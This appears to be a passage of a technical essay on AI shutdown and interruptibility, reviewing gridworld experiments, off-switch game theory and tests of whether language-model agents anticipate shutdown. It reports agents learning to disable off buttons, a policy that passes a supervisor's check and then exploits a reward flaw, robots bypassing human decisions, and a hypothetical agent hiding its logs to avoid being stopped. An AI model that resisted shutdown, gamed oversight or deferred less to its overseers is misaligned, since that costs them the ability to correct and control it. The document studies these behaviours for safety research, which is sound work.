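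According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the direct route takes 8 steps and returns 42 points, while the route over the button takes 12 steps and returns 38. An interrupted run returns −100. If p is the probability of interruption, the direct route returns on average

42(1 − p) − 100p = 42 − 142p.

The direct route averages 38 points, the same as the detour, when the interruption rate p is 4/142, or about 2.8%. At a rate of 1%, the direct route averages 40.6 points, so the detour isn't worth taking. At 50%, the direct route averages −29, so an agent that maximises its total reward should take the detour to the button.

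Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms on the grid for a million steps each. A2C, which adjusts its policy directly according to the rewards that follow its actions, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an elaborate form of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table, learned to take the direct route. To get this result, they had to change Rainbow's code so that when the robot chose "left" and the interruption replaced this with "up", Rainbow learned from "up". If it had learned from "left", it would have treated the interruption as a feature of the corridor that sometimes makes moving left fail.

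They expected algorithms that learn about their own behaviour, such as Sarsa, to avoid interruptions, and algorithms that can learn about one policy while following another, such as Q-learning, to ignore them. Langlois and Everitt showed that this distinction doesn't reliably predict which algorithms avoid interruptions, because Virtual Sarsa learns about its own policy and still ignores them. In their version of the grid, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. Some Virtual Sarsa runs switched between strategies late in training, probably because the learning rate was fixed. Their proofs require a decreasing rate, but that made learning too slow to be practical, even in a grid this small.

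Another of the grids showed a disadvantage of ignoring overrides. A robot could get a small reward by drinking whisky on its way to the goal, but random actions then replaced its own 90% of the time. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, while the two algorithms that disabled the off switch avoided it. An algorithm that ignores an operator's overrides will also ignore damage to the agent if both are recorded the same way. A designer can sometimes get the desired behaviour in both cases by recording the whisky's effect as part of the environment and the operator's interventions as overrides.

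### A supervisor that simulates the agent

Langlois and Everitt also designed a task to separate the two incentives. The agent first chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. In the simulation, it gets 0 points for completing the task and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In reality, it gets 2 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks whether its policy would exploit the flaw in the simulation. If so, the supervisor makes the agent abort, and the agent loses 3 points.

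Each algorithm was trained 100 times, and every run of the same algorithm ended with the same policy. The last column shows each policy's average reward under these rules.

| Algorithm | Chooses to work in | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, has to abort | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, has to abort | 0.6 |
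| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

Empirical Sarsa avoids the place where the supervisor would stop it, but doesn't learn that behaving better in the simulation would let it act freely in reality. Evolution strategies find the policy that passes the check and then exploits the flaw. An honest policy, which always chooses reality and completes the task in both places, would average 1.8 points.

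Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are preferable here despite earning the least reward. Agents trained with these algorithms openly try to exploit the flaw in the reward, so the supervisor can notice and correct it.

### When Q-learning disables the button

Riedl and Harrison tested Q-learning on a different task and found that the agent did learn to disable its off switch. The agent earns 10 points for each step in a blue cell and loses 1 point for each step elsewhere. A simulated person walks around the grid and sometimes touches a button, and remote control then steers the agent away from the blue cell. The agent can go to the button and disable it. Training lasted 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each.

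| Situation | Reward per trial | Disables the button |
|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions begin after training | 5,655 | No |
| Interruptions during training | 9,945 | Yes |

In the second case, the person pressed the button 50 times, and the agent lost an average of about 86 points per press. Disabling the button loses 22 points, so it is worthwhile if the agent would otherwise face more than about one press in every four trials. Yet the agent that had never been interrupted in training let all 50 presses happen. Its table had no record of the points lost to a press, and it had finished learning.

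The third case seems to contradict the theorem about Q-learning. The agent probably recorded each remote-controlled move as a result of its own attempt to stay in the blue cell, so the interruption counted as part of the environment and lowered the value of staying there. Leike and colleagues had to correct this mistake in Rainbow. Q-learning therefore ignores interruptions only if its records show which action was carried out.

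Riedl and Harrison's remedy is to hide the interruption from the agent. When someone presses the button, the agent's sensors and controls switch to a simulation where it keeps earning reward, while a person steers the real machine. The agent is reconnected to the machine only after a copy of the agent has brought it back to a state with the highest reward seen so far. In the test, the agent earned the full 9,967 points and left the button alone, although the machine spent 263 steps away from the blue cell or on the way back.

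When they returned control immediately instead, the agent still didn't disable the button but earned only 9,758 points, because it lost reward on the way back. When they then moved the button and removed the penalty for being outside the blue cell, the agent disabled the button every time. They offer no proof that the full method always works. The method also requires a simulation that the agent can't tell from reality, and an agent that can't inspect or change its own circuits.

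### Shorter horizons

Another way to reduce the incentive is to discount later rewards more heavily, as in the earlier shutdown example. In the off-switch grid, this raises the interruption rate at which the button becomes worthwhile:

| Discount factor γ | The button pays if the interruption rate is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% |
| 0.99 | 5.4% |
| 0.9 | 34% |
| 0.8 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 94% |

With γ at 0.8, the agent should take the direct route even though half its runs end in an interruption. But discounting also weakens the agent's reason to reach the goal. With γ at 0.5, the direct route without interruptions is worth −1.6 points and standing still until the end of the run is worth −2. A fully myopic agent, with γ at 0, has no preference at all, because every first step costs 1 point. (Such an agent may not need a world model either, as Richens and colleagues proved for goals that concern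 only the next state.)

Farquhar and colleagues (2025) proposed myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) as a way to keep useful long-term behaviour. MONA optimises each action only for its immediate reward, but that reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can then take a step whose benefits come much later, as long as the overseer approves. A later success does not reinforce an earlier step that the overseer did not value. The researchers tested MONA on short tasks with language models and on longer gridworld tasks where the agent could tamper with a sensor. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced undesirable multi-step plans, and MONA could prevent them even when nobody detected that the plans were undesirable.

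In the off-switch grid, a MONA agent would go to the button only if the overseer rated the steps towards it highly. The extra reward from uninterrupted runs would not teach it to go there. This protects against a plan that the overseer doesn't understand, but not against an overseer who thinks pressing the button is a good idea. The agent also can't discover good plans whose early steps look pointless to the overseer.

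### Training language models

Developers commonly train language-model agents with policy-gradient methods, which make an action more likely if a high reward followed it and less likely if a low reward did. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) describes one such method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several complete attempts from the same starting point and compares their total rewards, without learning a separate value for each state.

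Of the four objectives, this most resembles direct reward maximisation. If a person stops one attempt and it scores lower than the others in its group, GRPO will make the actions in that attempt less likely and those in the higher-scoring attempts more likely, including any action that prevented a stop. A2C, another policy-gradient method, learned to press the button. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search for a policy directly can easily be made safely interruptible.

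The resemblance isn't exact, however. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, alongside evolution strategies and Q-learning on a choice between three options with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The environment tended to carry out the options the policy made least likely. Evolution strategies learned to favour the worst option, so the environment usually carried out the best one, and the average reward was 0.55. REINFORCE averaged −0.54, slightly worse than Q-learning's −0.46. So a policy-gradient method may fail to find the most rewarding policy when something replaces its actions.

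This failure is less relevant when a person simply stops a language model, because the model chose every action up to that point and the stop is an event in its environment. The training algorithm can then connect the lost reward with the model's earlier actions, as Q-learning probably did in Riedl and Harrison's task.

Training would still teach avoidance only if interruptions occur during training and lower the score, and the model at least occasionally tries something that prevents them. The last condition may often not be met. Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of the 2017 grids, though not on the off-switch grid. In a boat race, the models moved back and forth over one rewarded tile and never tried completing a lap, so training had no successful lap to reinforce. Likewise, a model would not learn an avoidance strategy it never tries.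 But if a model already tends to try one, training could quickly strengthen that tendency.

Training can also teach a model to end its run early. In another grid, the smaller models learned to walk into water, which ended the run, because they lost 1 point for each step they spent searching for the goal. Being stopped would similarly improve the score of an agent that expects to lose more points by continuing. In the off-switch grid, by contrast, an interrupted robot keeps losing points until the run ends, so an interruption lowers its score.

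Developers might try to remove both incentives by discarding interrupted runs. Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is likely to introduce another bias. For example, an agent could raise its average score by getting itself stopped whenever a run was going badly, because those runs would no longer count.

Good results on the off-switch grid aren't always evidence that a model accepts interruption. Çağatan and Zhao also tested language models that they hadn't trained on the grid. One of them, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, averaged 41.3 points in uninterrupted runs, close to the 42 of the direct route. In its written reasoning, it misidentified the interruption cell as an object to collect. It entered the cell, and when it was shut down, it concluded that it had picked the object up.

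The proofs also describe a learner very different from a language model. They assume a separate table entry for every action in every state, and repeated visits to all of them. A language model shares its parameters across situations, and may never see the same long conversation twice. The proofs also assume a single learner. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that agents working together may learn from each other's interruptions as well as their own. Langlois and Everitt's framework therefore gives a reason to expect that reward-based training could teach a language model to avoid interruption, but doesn't show how often it does.

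### Resuming after an interruption

An agent that doesn't try to prevent an interruption may still have trouble afterwards. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied this in simulated drones in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*. A drone had to cross an area 20 metres wide while avoiding ten other aircraft it could see only intermittently. Its policy was recurrent, meaning it carried a memory from one step to the next. A supervisor occasionally took over the steering and later handed it back.

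During an override, the policy keeps updating its memory while the drone makes manoeuvres the policy didn't choose. Conrad and colleagues separated the effect on memory from the effect on position by copying an interrupted drone's memory into a matching drone that had flown without interruption. The copied memory alone increased collisions by 4.6%. Erasing the memory when the policy regained control made matters worse, because it also removed useful information about the other aircraft. One override of 20 steps caused more mission failures than four overrides of 5 steps each.

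They then gave the policy two extra inputs, its last proposed action and a signal for whether a supervisor had replaced that action. Three designs used these inputs in different ways. The rate of collisions caused by interruptions, counted after the policy regained control, fell from 0.15 with the standard design to between 0.04 and 0.06, a reduction of 74% in the best case. Performance without interruptions was no worse. In a trial where one person took over the steering by hand, the share of missions that failed because of the interruption fell from about 65% to between 21% and 25%. The benefit was less consistent when a supervisor intervened whenever another aircraft came too close, and one of the three designs did hardly better than the standard one.

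The drones used this information to recover from interruptions, not to avoid them. The signal appears only after a supervisor has replaced an action, so it works as feedback and gives no warning of the next override. In training, overrides began at random times, and nothing the drone did could make them less likely. The training algorithm also didn't directly reward or penalise the policy for proposed actions that the supervisor had replaced.

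If the overrides in training had depended on how close the drone came to other aircraft, the drone could have learned to prevent overrides by keeping its distance. Its operators would probably welcome this kind of avoidance, since it removes the reason for the override and they can still intervene.

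## Is a person who intervenes a disturbance like any other?

A person who intervenes is a disturbance only if the intervention pushes something the agent regulates off its target. Unlike bad weather, people respond to what the agent does, and they may intervene because of information the agent lacks. An agent whose objective is to do what the person wants can therefore have a reason to accept an interruption. That reason gets weaker if the person makes mistakes, and it can disappear if the agent's beliefs are wrong.

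### Commands and disturbances

In a control diagram, an operator's command normally enters as a new set point, while a disturbance enters somewhere else. If someone turns a thermostat down from 20 °C to 17 °C, the controller lets the room cool. If someone opens a window instead, perhaps also to cool the room, the set point stays at 20 °C and the controller heats the room to counteract the cold air.

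A stop button can either change a controller's set point or act as a disturbance. Suppose a controller with integral action keeps a conveyor belt moving at 1 metre per second. If the button changes the set point to zero, the error becomes −1 metre per second, and the controller slows the motor until the belt stops. If the button clamps a brake onto the belt, the set point is still 1 metre per second. The measured speed falls, the sum of past errors grows, and the controller drives the motor harder and harder against the brake. The controller is the same in both cases, and nothing in it represents a wish to keep the belt moving.

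Ashby describes a compressed-air crane in which the operator's movement is both a command and a disturbance. The operator lifts one end of a light rod an inch, which pushes a valve at the other end down an inch. Less air escapes, so the pressure rises and a bellows lifts the load and the rod's pivot until the valve is back where it was. The machine appears to copy the operator's movement if you watch the load, but to cancel it if you watch the valve.

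### What the agent regulates

The same choice of variable determines whether an AI agent has anything to resist. For example, three robots that sort boxes could each have a different quantity to keep on target. An operator may press a button that orders a robot to stop for an hour.

| Regulated variable | Error after an hour without a press | Error after an hour with a press |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes sorted, with a target of 60 | 0 | 60 |
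| Difference between boxes sorted and boxes currently ordered | 0 | 0 |
| Battery charge, with a target of 100% | 20% | 0 |

Only the robot that counts boxes has a reason to resist being stopped. The robot that follows the current order has no error either way, because pressing the stop button changes the order to zero boxes. The robot that regulates its battery does better when stopped, so it has a reason to get itself stopped. The order-following robot could also acquire such a reason if it usually manages only 55 of the 60 boxes, because a press then reduces its error from 5 to 0. The order-following robot also has no reason to repair a broken button, since an order that never arrives causes no error.

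A controller that only reacts just needs a set point that changes when someone presses the button. If an agent predicts, its preferences between being stopped and not being stopped also matter before anyone presses it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can leave a stop button alone, press it, or make a press less likely. The theorem has six assumptions, including that the agent cares only about outcomes and not about whether it has interfered with the button. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects without a press will reliably try to prevent one, and an agent that prefers what it expects after a press will press the button itself. For example, if blocking the button cuts the chance of a press from 30% to 10%, the box-counting robot raises its expected total from 42 boxes to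 54.

Thorstad's dog, out for a walk, picks up something unmentionable and drops it when told to. The dog would prefer to eat the thing if nobody objected, so its obedience depends on a preference that applies once it has been given an order. Thorstad uses the example to distinguish conditional from unconditional preferences. Thornley's agents act on their unconditional preferences, and some natural replies to the theorem reject the assumption about interference. An agent that treats blocking the button as bad in itself, whatever the result, is outside the theorem. (Training can also teach an agent to avoid interruption without any comparison of this kind, as it did in the off-switch grid.)

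### Opponents that respond

The physical disturbances in earlier sections did not depend on the controller's plans. In a 1950 passage quoted in *Norbert Wiener's Animal/Machine*, Wiener discussed how such obstacles differ from an opponent who adapts. He asked whether the scientist's enemy, disorganisation, is a Manichaean or an Augustinian devil. The Manichaean devil is a real opponent, who bluffs and changes tactics when someone begins to see through them. The Augustinian devil is only the absence of order. Wiener placed nature with the Augustinian devil, because it may be very hard to understand but doesn't change its laws to keep a physicist confused.

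Ashby pointed out that regulation against an opponent who responds becomes a problem in game theory. When a predator attacks, each of its moves may depend on how the prey answered the last one. Ashby's table of disturbances, responses and outcomes is identical to what game theorists call a payoff matrix. He also described inherited traits as a species' opening moves, and gave "Grow teeth" as an example of a good one.

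We can turn the room with the faulty ventilation system into such a game. The table gives the size of the settled deviation, in degrees, for three of the controllers from that example.

| Controller | Steady draught | Alternating air | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 2.86 | 1.54 | 2.86 |
| Feedback with integral action | 0 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Feedback with alternating memory | 2.11 | 0 | 2.11 |

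If the air comes from a fault, an engineer can observe the pattern for a day and install the controller that removes it. If a prankster chooses between the two patterns and knows which controller is running, the engineer should expect the worst case and install integral action, which limits the deviation to 1.60 degrees. This is a minimax choice, which means it makes the worst possible result as small as it can be. If the prankster can't find out which controller is running, the engineer can do better by choosing at random, using integral action 57% of the time and the alternating memory 43% of the time. The average deviation is then about 0.91 degrees whichever pattern the prankster picks.

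Robust control engineers often make minimax choices, planning for the worst case as if against an opponent, even when the disturbance is only weather. In H-infinity control, a common method, they limit the largest possible ratio of error to disturbance across every disturbance that could occur. They accept worse performance on ordinary days in return for a guarantee on the worst day.

A supervisor fits neither of Wiener's devils, because supervisors respond to an agent as an opponent would but usually aren't trying to defeat it. To the supervisor, the agent's mistakes are the disturbance and the stop button is a means of regulation. An agent that prepared for the most damaging possible use of the button would be preparing for a supervisor who probably doesn't exist.

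### Predictions that change what they predict

In 1978, Rosen asked when one system can contain a predictive model of another. A reservoir is a fairly easy case, because the water doesn't respond to the forecast itself. A supervisor is harder to model, because they may also be predicting the agent.

Suppose an agent forecasts a 30% chance that its supervisor will stop it today, which is correct if the agent carries on as usual. But the agent hides its logs whenever its forecast is above 20%, and the supervisor stops 90% of the agents whose logs go missing. By acting on the forecast, the agent raises its chance of being stopped to 90% and makes the forecast wrong. A forecast of 90% would have been correct, but only because the agent would have hidden its logs in response.

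Now suppose the agent asks for a review instead, which lowers the chance of a stop from 30% to 5%. If it forecasts 30%, it asks for a review and the true chance is 5%. If it forecasts 5%, it carries on and the true chance is 30%. No forecast is accurate, because the agent's response changes abruptly at 20%. If the agent gradually became more careful as its forecast rose, so that the chance of a stop was 30% minus half the forecast, a forecast of 20% would be right.

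The agent can avoid the problem by making a separate forecast for each action: 30% if it carries on, 5% if it asks for a review and 90% if it hides its logs. Choosing an action doesn't make the forecast for that action wrong. In *Some Foundational Issues Concerning Anticipatory Systems*, Chrisley similarly suggests that a system can anticipate better if it models how its own output and its environment affect its future input.

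Separate forecasts for each action work only if the supervisor responds to what the agent actually does. A supervisor who inspects the agent's whole policy, like the one who simulated the agent in Langlois and Everitt's experiment, may stop it for what it would do in another situation. The chance of a stop after a given action then depends on the policy that produced the action, so the agent would need a forecast for each policy it might follow.

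### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents the best-known model of an intervention that carries information. A robot considering an action can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth zero; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to maximise the human's utility, but only the human knows whether the action would be good.

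Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

on average. If the human always judges correctly, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6,

because the human stops the robot in exactly the cases where the action would do harm. The robot should therefore leave the switch alone.

Lightning that switched the robot off just as often would stop 40% of the good actions as well as 40% of the bad ones, so waiting would be worth 60% of 2, or 1.2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that if the robot treats the human's decision as random, waiting is never better than its best alternative. Waiting becomes worthwhile when the human's decision depends on how good the action is.

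In Ashby's terms, the human gives the robot a sensor for a disturbance it can't detect itself, namely its own mistake about what people want. The press comes before the action takes effect, so it also provides preview. But a robot with a different objective, such as the one that counts boxes, gains nothing from information about what the operator wants, even if the operator is always right.

### When the person makes mistakes

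If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

The value of deferring falls below 2, the value of acting, when e is above 40%. The same calculation for other probabilities shows that, when the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot should defer if the human is wrong less often than the robot's own best guess.

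| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate above which deferring doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

A robot that was completely certain would have no reason to defer to anyone who ever made a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this in some cases, such as a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They also model a more typical human who errs mainly when little is at stake, and these errors do less to weaken the case for deferring.

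Making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants can worsen its results. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.99 that an action is good, and the human errs 5% of the time. A robot that uses 0.6 instead will defer to the human and average 9.4 points, rather than the 9.8 it would average by acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss increases with the number of actions the robot has to choose from.

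A robot may also become less willing to defer as it learns. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model a robot that learns a person's taste in risotto from comparisons between recipes. They confirm that when people's judgement is imperfect, a robot leaves its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what they want. More comparisons reduce that uncertainty, so unless the person's judgement improves too, the robot's reason to defer should weaken. Benavoli and colleagues also criticise an earlier version of the game, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), for representing an irrational human as someone who minimises their own utility. Few people are wrong so consistently, and a robot that could recognise such a person could do the opposite of what they decided.

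Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that even rare human mistakes can give a robot reason not to defer. In one example, a robot assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel for its user, Alice. It considers every value from −10 to 90 equally likely for what the booking is worth to her. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking Alice first would be worth 40.5 if her answers were always right. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, perhaps because she misspeaks or is deceiving herself, the robot should book without asking.

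Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likened deferring to receiving free information, which, by a well-known theorem, never makes a rational decision worse. Neth points out that a robot that defers also gives up the option of hearing a refusal and acting anyway, whereas merely receiving information leaves that option open. In the hotel example with a 2% error rate, a robot that kept this option would book even after Alice said no. The theorem therefore gives the robot a reason to listen to her, but not always to obey her. It also assumes that the robot maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Neth doubts that real systems will meet these conditions, partly because exact updating is computationally intractable.

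One reply is that a robot with good reason to distrust an answer should not follow it. Neth accepts this for a robot with sensible initial beliefs. But the game was meant to spare designers from specifying exactly what people want, and specifying the right initial beliefs may be just as hard.

Larger losses make acting without permission less attractive if the robot accounts for them. If a bad action loses 100 instead of 10, acting at once is worth −34. The robot should then defer if the human errs less than about 13% of the time, and otherwise switch itself off. The danger is that the robot underestimates an irreversible loss. Neth illustrates this with Stuart Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange.

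### When each knows something different

A robot may also have a reason to bypass a person who never makes a mistake. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, consider an assistant that has obtained a program to delete some files. The human knows which version of the operating system the computer has, and the assistant knows which version the program is for. All four combinations are equally likely, with these payoffs if the program runs:

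| Computer | Program for version 1.0 | Program for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human does best by allowing the program on version 2.0 and refusing it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4, or 1. The pair does best if the assistant runs the older program without asking and waits only with the newer one, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 1.75. The assistant should therefore bypass the switch half the time, even though it and the human are both rational and have the same goal.

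If the assistant could tell the human which program it had, the human could run only compatible ones, for an average payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues proved that an assistant can always defer without loss if it can communicate everything it observes. But in some games, giving the human more information, giving the assistant less, or letting them communicate a limited amount makes the best assistant defer less often.

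### When the robot's beliefs are wrong

So far, the robot's beliefs about the human's preferences have been reasonable. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a robot whose programmers have made a mistake. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot learns a human's goal while helping to achieve it.)

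In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of robots, a sign error has changed the formula to 2 + 52θ. The risky action then appears to be worth 2 or 54, so these robots prefer it whatever θ is. They can still learn something about θ from an order to shut down, but nothing they learn about θ could change their decision.

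A faulty robot and θ = 1 occur together 5% of the time, which contributes −2.5 to the average result. The remaining cases contribute at most 1.9, so the human would do better not to use these robots. The off-switch game supports making robots uncertain, and Carey's robot is uncertain, but about the wrong thing, because a robot can accept correction only for errors that its model includes as possibilities.

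Carey then considers a robot with a built-in rule that makes it shut down on command. The human can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot will take a route on which it never receives the command, if one exists. A large reward for shutting down makes even the working robots shut down. A reward that exactly offsets what the robot expects to lose is also unreliable, because the robot will avoid the command if the other route offers even a small benefit.

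Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even when the rest of the system contains serious errors. The robot would also need some incentive to keep the module and none to remove it. Carey thinks this is feasible within the CIRL framework but does not provide a design.

### Replies to the objection

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether the behaviour of these robots is desirable or a flaw. Milli and colleagues argued in 2017 that a robot should sometimes disobey a person who is behaving irrationally. To check the robot's model, they proposed that it obey every order for a trial period and compare the orders with its predictions. If it predicts them badly, it obeys every order from then on. Carey objects that a flawed model can pass this check. A robot that can't distinguish a good action from a similar bad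 one may predict every order correctly and then carry out the bad action each time.

Another approach is to state exactly what has to be true for the robot to be safe. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent never keeps running when a vigilant human would want it to stop, provided that four conditions hold:

- The agent's observations reveal the value of a hidden variable in the model.
- The agent's own decision determines whether it shuts down.
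- The human never requests an unnecessary shutdown.
- The agent knows everything the human has observed.

These conditions are hard to meet. The hotel example violates the third if Alice sometimes refuses a booking she would have liked, and the file example violates the fourth.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) concludes that combining everything into one reward causes the problem. It considers environments where an agent can either shut down and receive no further reward, or tamper with its reward so that every later step gives more than twice the normal maximum. No single reward function makes an agent that maximises its total reward accept correction in all such environments. The paper proposes giving the agent several rewards in strict order of priority, with safety before the task.

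In the ten-point example, such a robot would first reject any option that bypassed the switch, and only then consider the points. It would defer even to a human who was wrong half the time, scoring an average of 1 point instead of 2. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", a loss of this general kind, and that better evidence about how much agents resist shutdown would help designers decide whether to accept it. The ranking protects the switch only if the robot can recognise which actions would bypass it.

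Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, find a different cause of trouble in how a robot interprets people. In their example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks, and only the person knows which of two shapes they are building. The person's next block can go on top or at the side if the shape is an L, but it has to go at the side if they are building the other shape.

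Suppose the person wants the other shape, but the robot starts with an 80% belief in the L. The person places a block at the side. A robot that assumes people act as if they were alone reasons that someone building an L would do this half the time, and someone building the other shape would do it every time. Its belief in the other shape rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3,

so it still completes the L. If the person places the block on top instead, the result is also an L. Neither move can correct the robot, and the same is true whenever its initial belief in the L is above two thirds.

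Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that assumes people choose their actions partly to inform it. Under this assumption, someone who wanted an L would have placed the block on top, because the robot couldn't mistake that placement for the other shape. A block at the side is clear evidence for the other shape, whatever the robot's earlier estimate was. The robot predicts a person who is predicting a simpler robot. The researchers proved that no further levels of prediction are necessary for this class of games.

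Other researchers have worried that such a robot will misunderstand people who aren't trying to teach it anything. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that people at least have more control over the result, because the robot responds more to what they do. Their analysis leaves out unusual moves, such as putting a block far from the others, which might make a real robot lose confidence and stop. It also assumes that the person's goal is on the robot's list. A person who wanted the robot to stop for a reason missing from that list would face the problem Carey described.

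## Do language-model agents react or anticipate, and how could one tell?

Language-model agents react to error messages and test results, and they can act on a written warning before the event it describes. But acting early doesn't prove that an agent anticipated the event, because it might have done the same without the warning. To find out, an experimenter has to vary the warning and the event separately. Researchers have found that some neural networks internally look ahead, mostly to their own next moves or words. The shutdown tests described below mainly measure how models respond after being told about a shutdown or replacement, so they are weak evidence about whether an agent would prepare for one that nobody mentioned.

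### A predictor inside a loop

A language model predicts how a text continues. To turn it into an agent, developers surround it with ordinary software, called the runtime. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (Sainburg and Weinreb, 2026) describes the usual cycle. The runtime assembles a text containing the user's goal, descriptions of the available tools and a record of events so far. The model continues this text with some reasoning and a request to use a tool. The runtime runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again, until a stopping rule ends the run.

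*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) writes the agent as two equations:

a(t) = π(o(t), m(t); θ)

m(t+1) = μ(m(t), o(t), a(t))

Here o is the latest observation, m is the memory, a is the action and π is the policy. The underlying model is θ, whose parameters come from training. The rule μ updates the memory, for example by shortening an old conversation. Only θ has no time index. If the parameters stay fixed during a run, anything the agent learns in that run has to be in m.

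Suppose an agent has to make a program pass 20 tests. The regulated variable is the number of failing tests, and the set point is zero. If three tests fail, the runtime adds their error messages to the record and the model proposes a change based on them, which is feedback. Now suppose the agent reads that the next version of a software library will remove a function the program uses. If the agent replaces the function before upgrading, it is using feedforward, because it corrects for the disturbance before any test fails.

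An agent that writes a plan before acting follows it in open loop until the first result comes back. It can then revise the plan, much as a model predictive controller does. The larger each action is, the longer the agent relies on its predictions. An agent that writes a 200-line script and runs it once gets one result for all 200 lines, while an agent that runs one command at a time gets a result after each command.

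The memory rule μ also affects what the agent can anticipate. If the runtime shortens the record and drops a notice from an hour ago, the model can't act on it, just as the delivery robot couldn't choose the right corridor without some memory of the sign. The runtime can also protect files from a shutdown whatever the model predicts, by saving them all every five minutes. So an experimenter who finds the files saved still has to check whether the model or the runtime saved them.

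### How this differs from a brain

Sainburg and Weinreb call the boundary between model and runtime the "Cartesian cut", after Descartes' division between mind and body. They contrast it with the layers of control in an animal. Fast circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem correct posture and breathing. The cerebellum uses errors to calibrate movement. The cortex adds predictions that influence these older loops without replacing them. Each layer has its own state and way of learning, and prediction survives in the brain because it improves control.

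Developers build language-model agents in the opposite order. They first train a model to predict text, then add control. Information passes between the model and the runtime only as text or a similar code, so the model can't use anything the runtime leaves out. According to Sainburg and Weinreb, this makes agents sensitive to small changes in how the runtime words or formats the record. The model can also be poor at predicting the effects of its own actions, because it learned mostly from records of other people's actions.

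But those records also include people's precautions, so a model can propose a backup before an upgrade without ever having lost a database.

Reinforcement learning moves some of the control from the runtime into the model. An agent trained on the results of its tool use can learn when to stop, what to remember and how to recover from errors, which rules in the runtime previously determined. Sainburg and Weinreb expect this trend to continue, and warn that it leaves fewer places where people can intervene from outside. For example, a 100-step limit in the runtime ends the run whatever the model predicts, but a learned habit of stopping may fail in an unfamiliar situation.

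Their comparison is a conceptual argument rather than an experiment, and it doesn't settle whether an agent anticipates. Rosen's reservoir computer also keeps its prediction separate from the gates, yet it meets his definition of anticipation.

### How to separate anticipation from reaction

An agent cleaning a large data file on a rented server would lose its unsaved work if the server restarted. Saving takes five minutes, during which the agent can't do anything else. In the ordinary run, the agent reads a notice that the server will restart in 30 minutes and saves its work. The server then restarts.

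At least three kinds of agent would pass this test. One saves every 20 minutes whatever happens. Another saves whenever it reads the word "restart". A third predicts that it will lose its work and saves because of that prediction. The table shows how their behavior differs when the experimenter changes the run.

| Run | Saves by the clock | Saves at the word "restart" | Saves because of a prediction |
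|---|---|---|---|
| Notice, then restart | Saves in time | Saves in time | Saves in time |
| Notice, but no restart | Saves | Saves | Saves |
| Restart without notice | Saves | Doesn't save | Doesn't save |
| Notice of a restart in 60 minutes | Saves at the usual time | Saves at the usual time | Can save later |
| Notice about a different server | Saves | Saves | Doesn't save |

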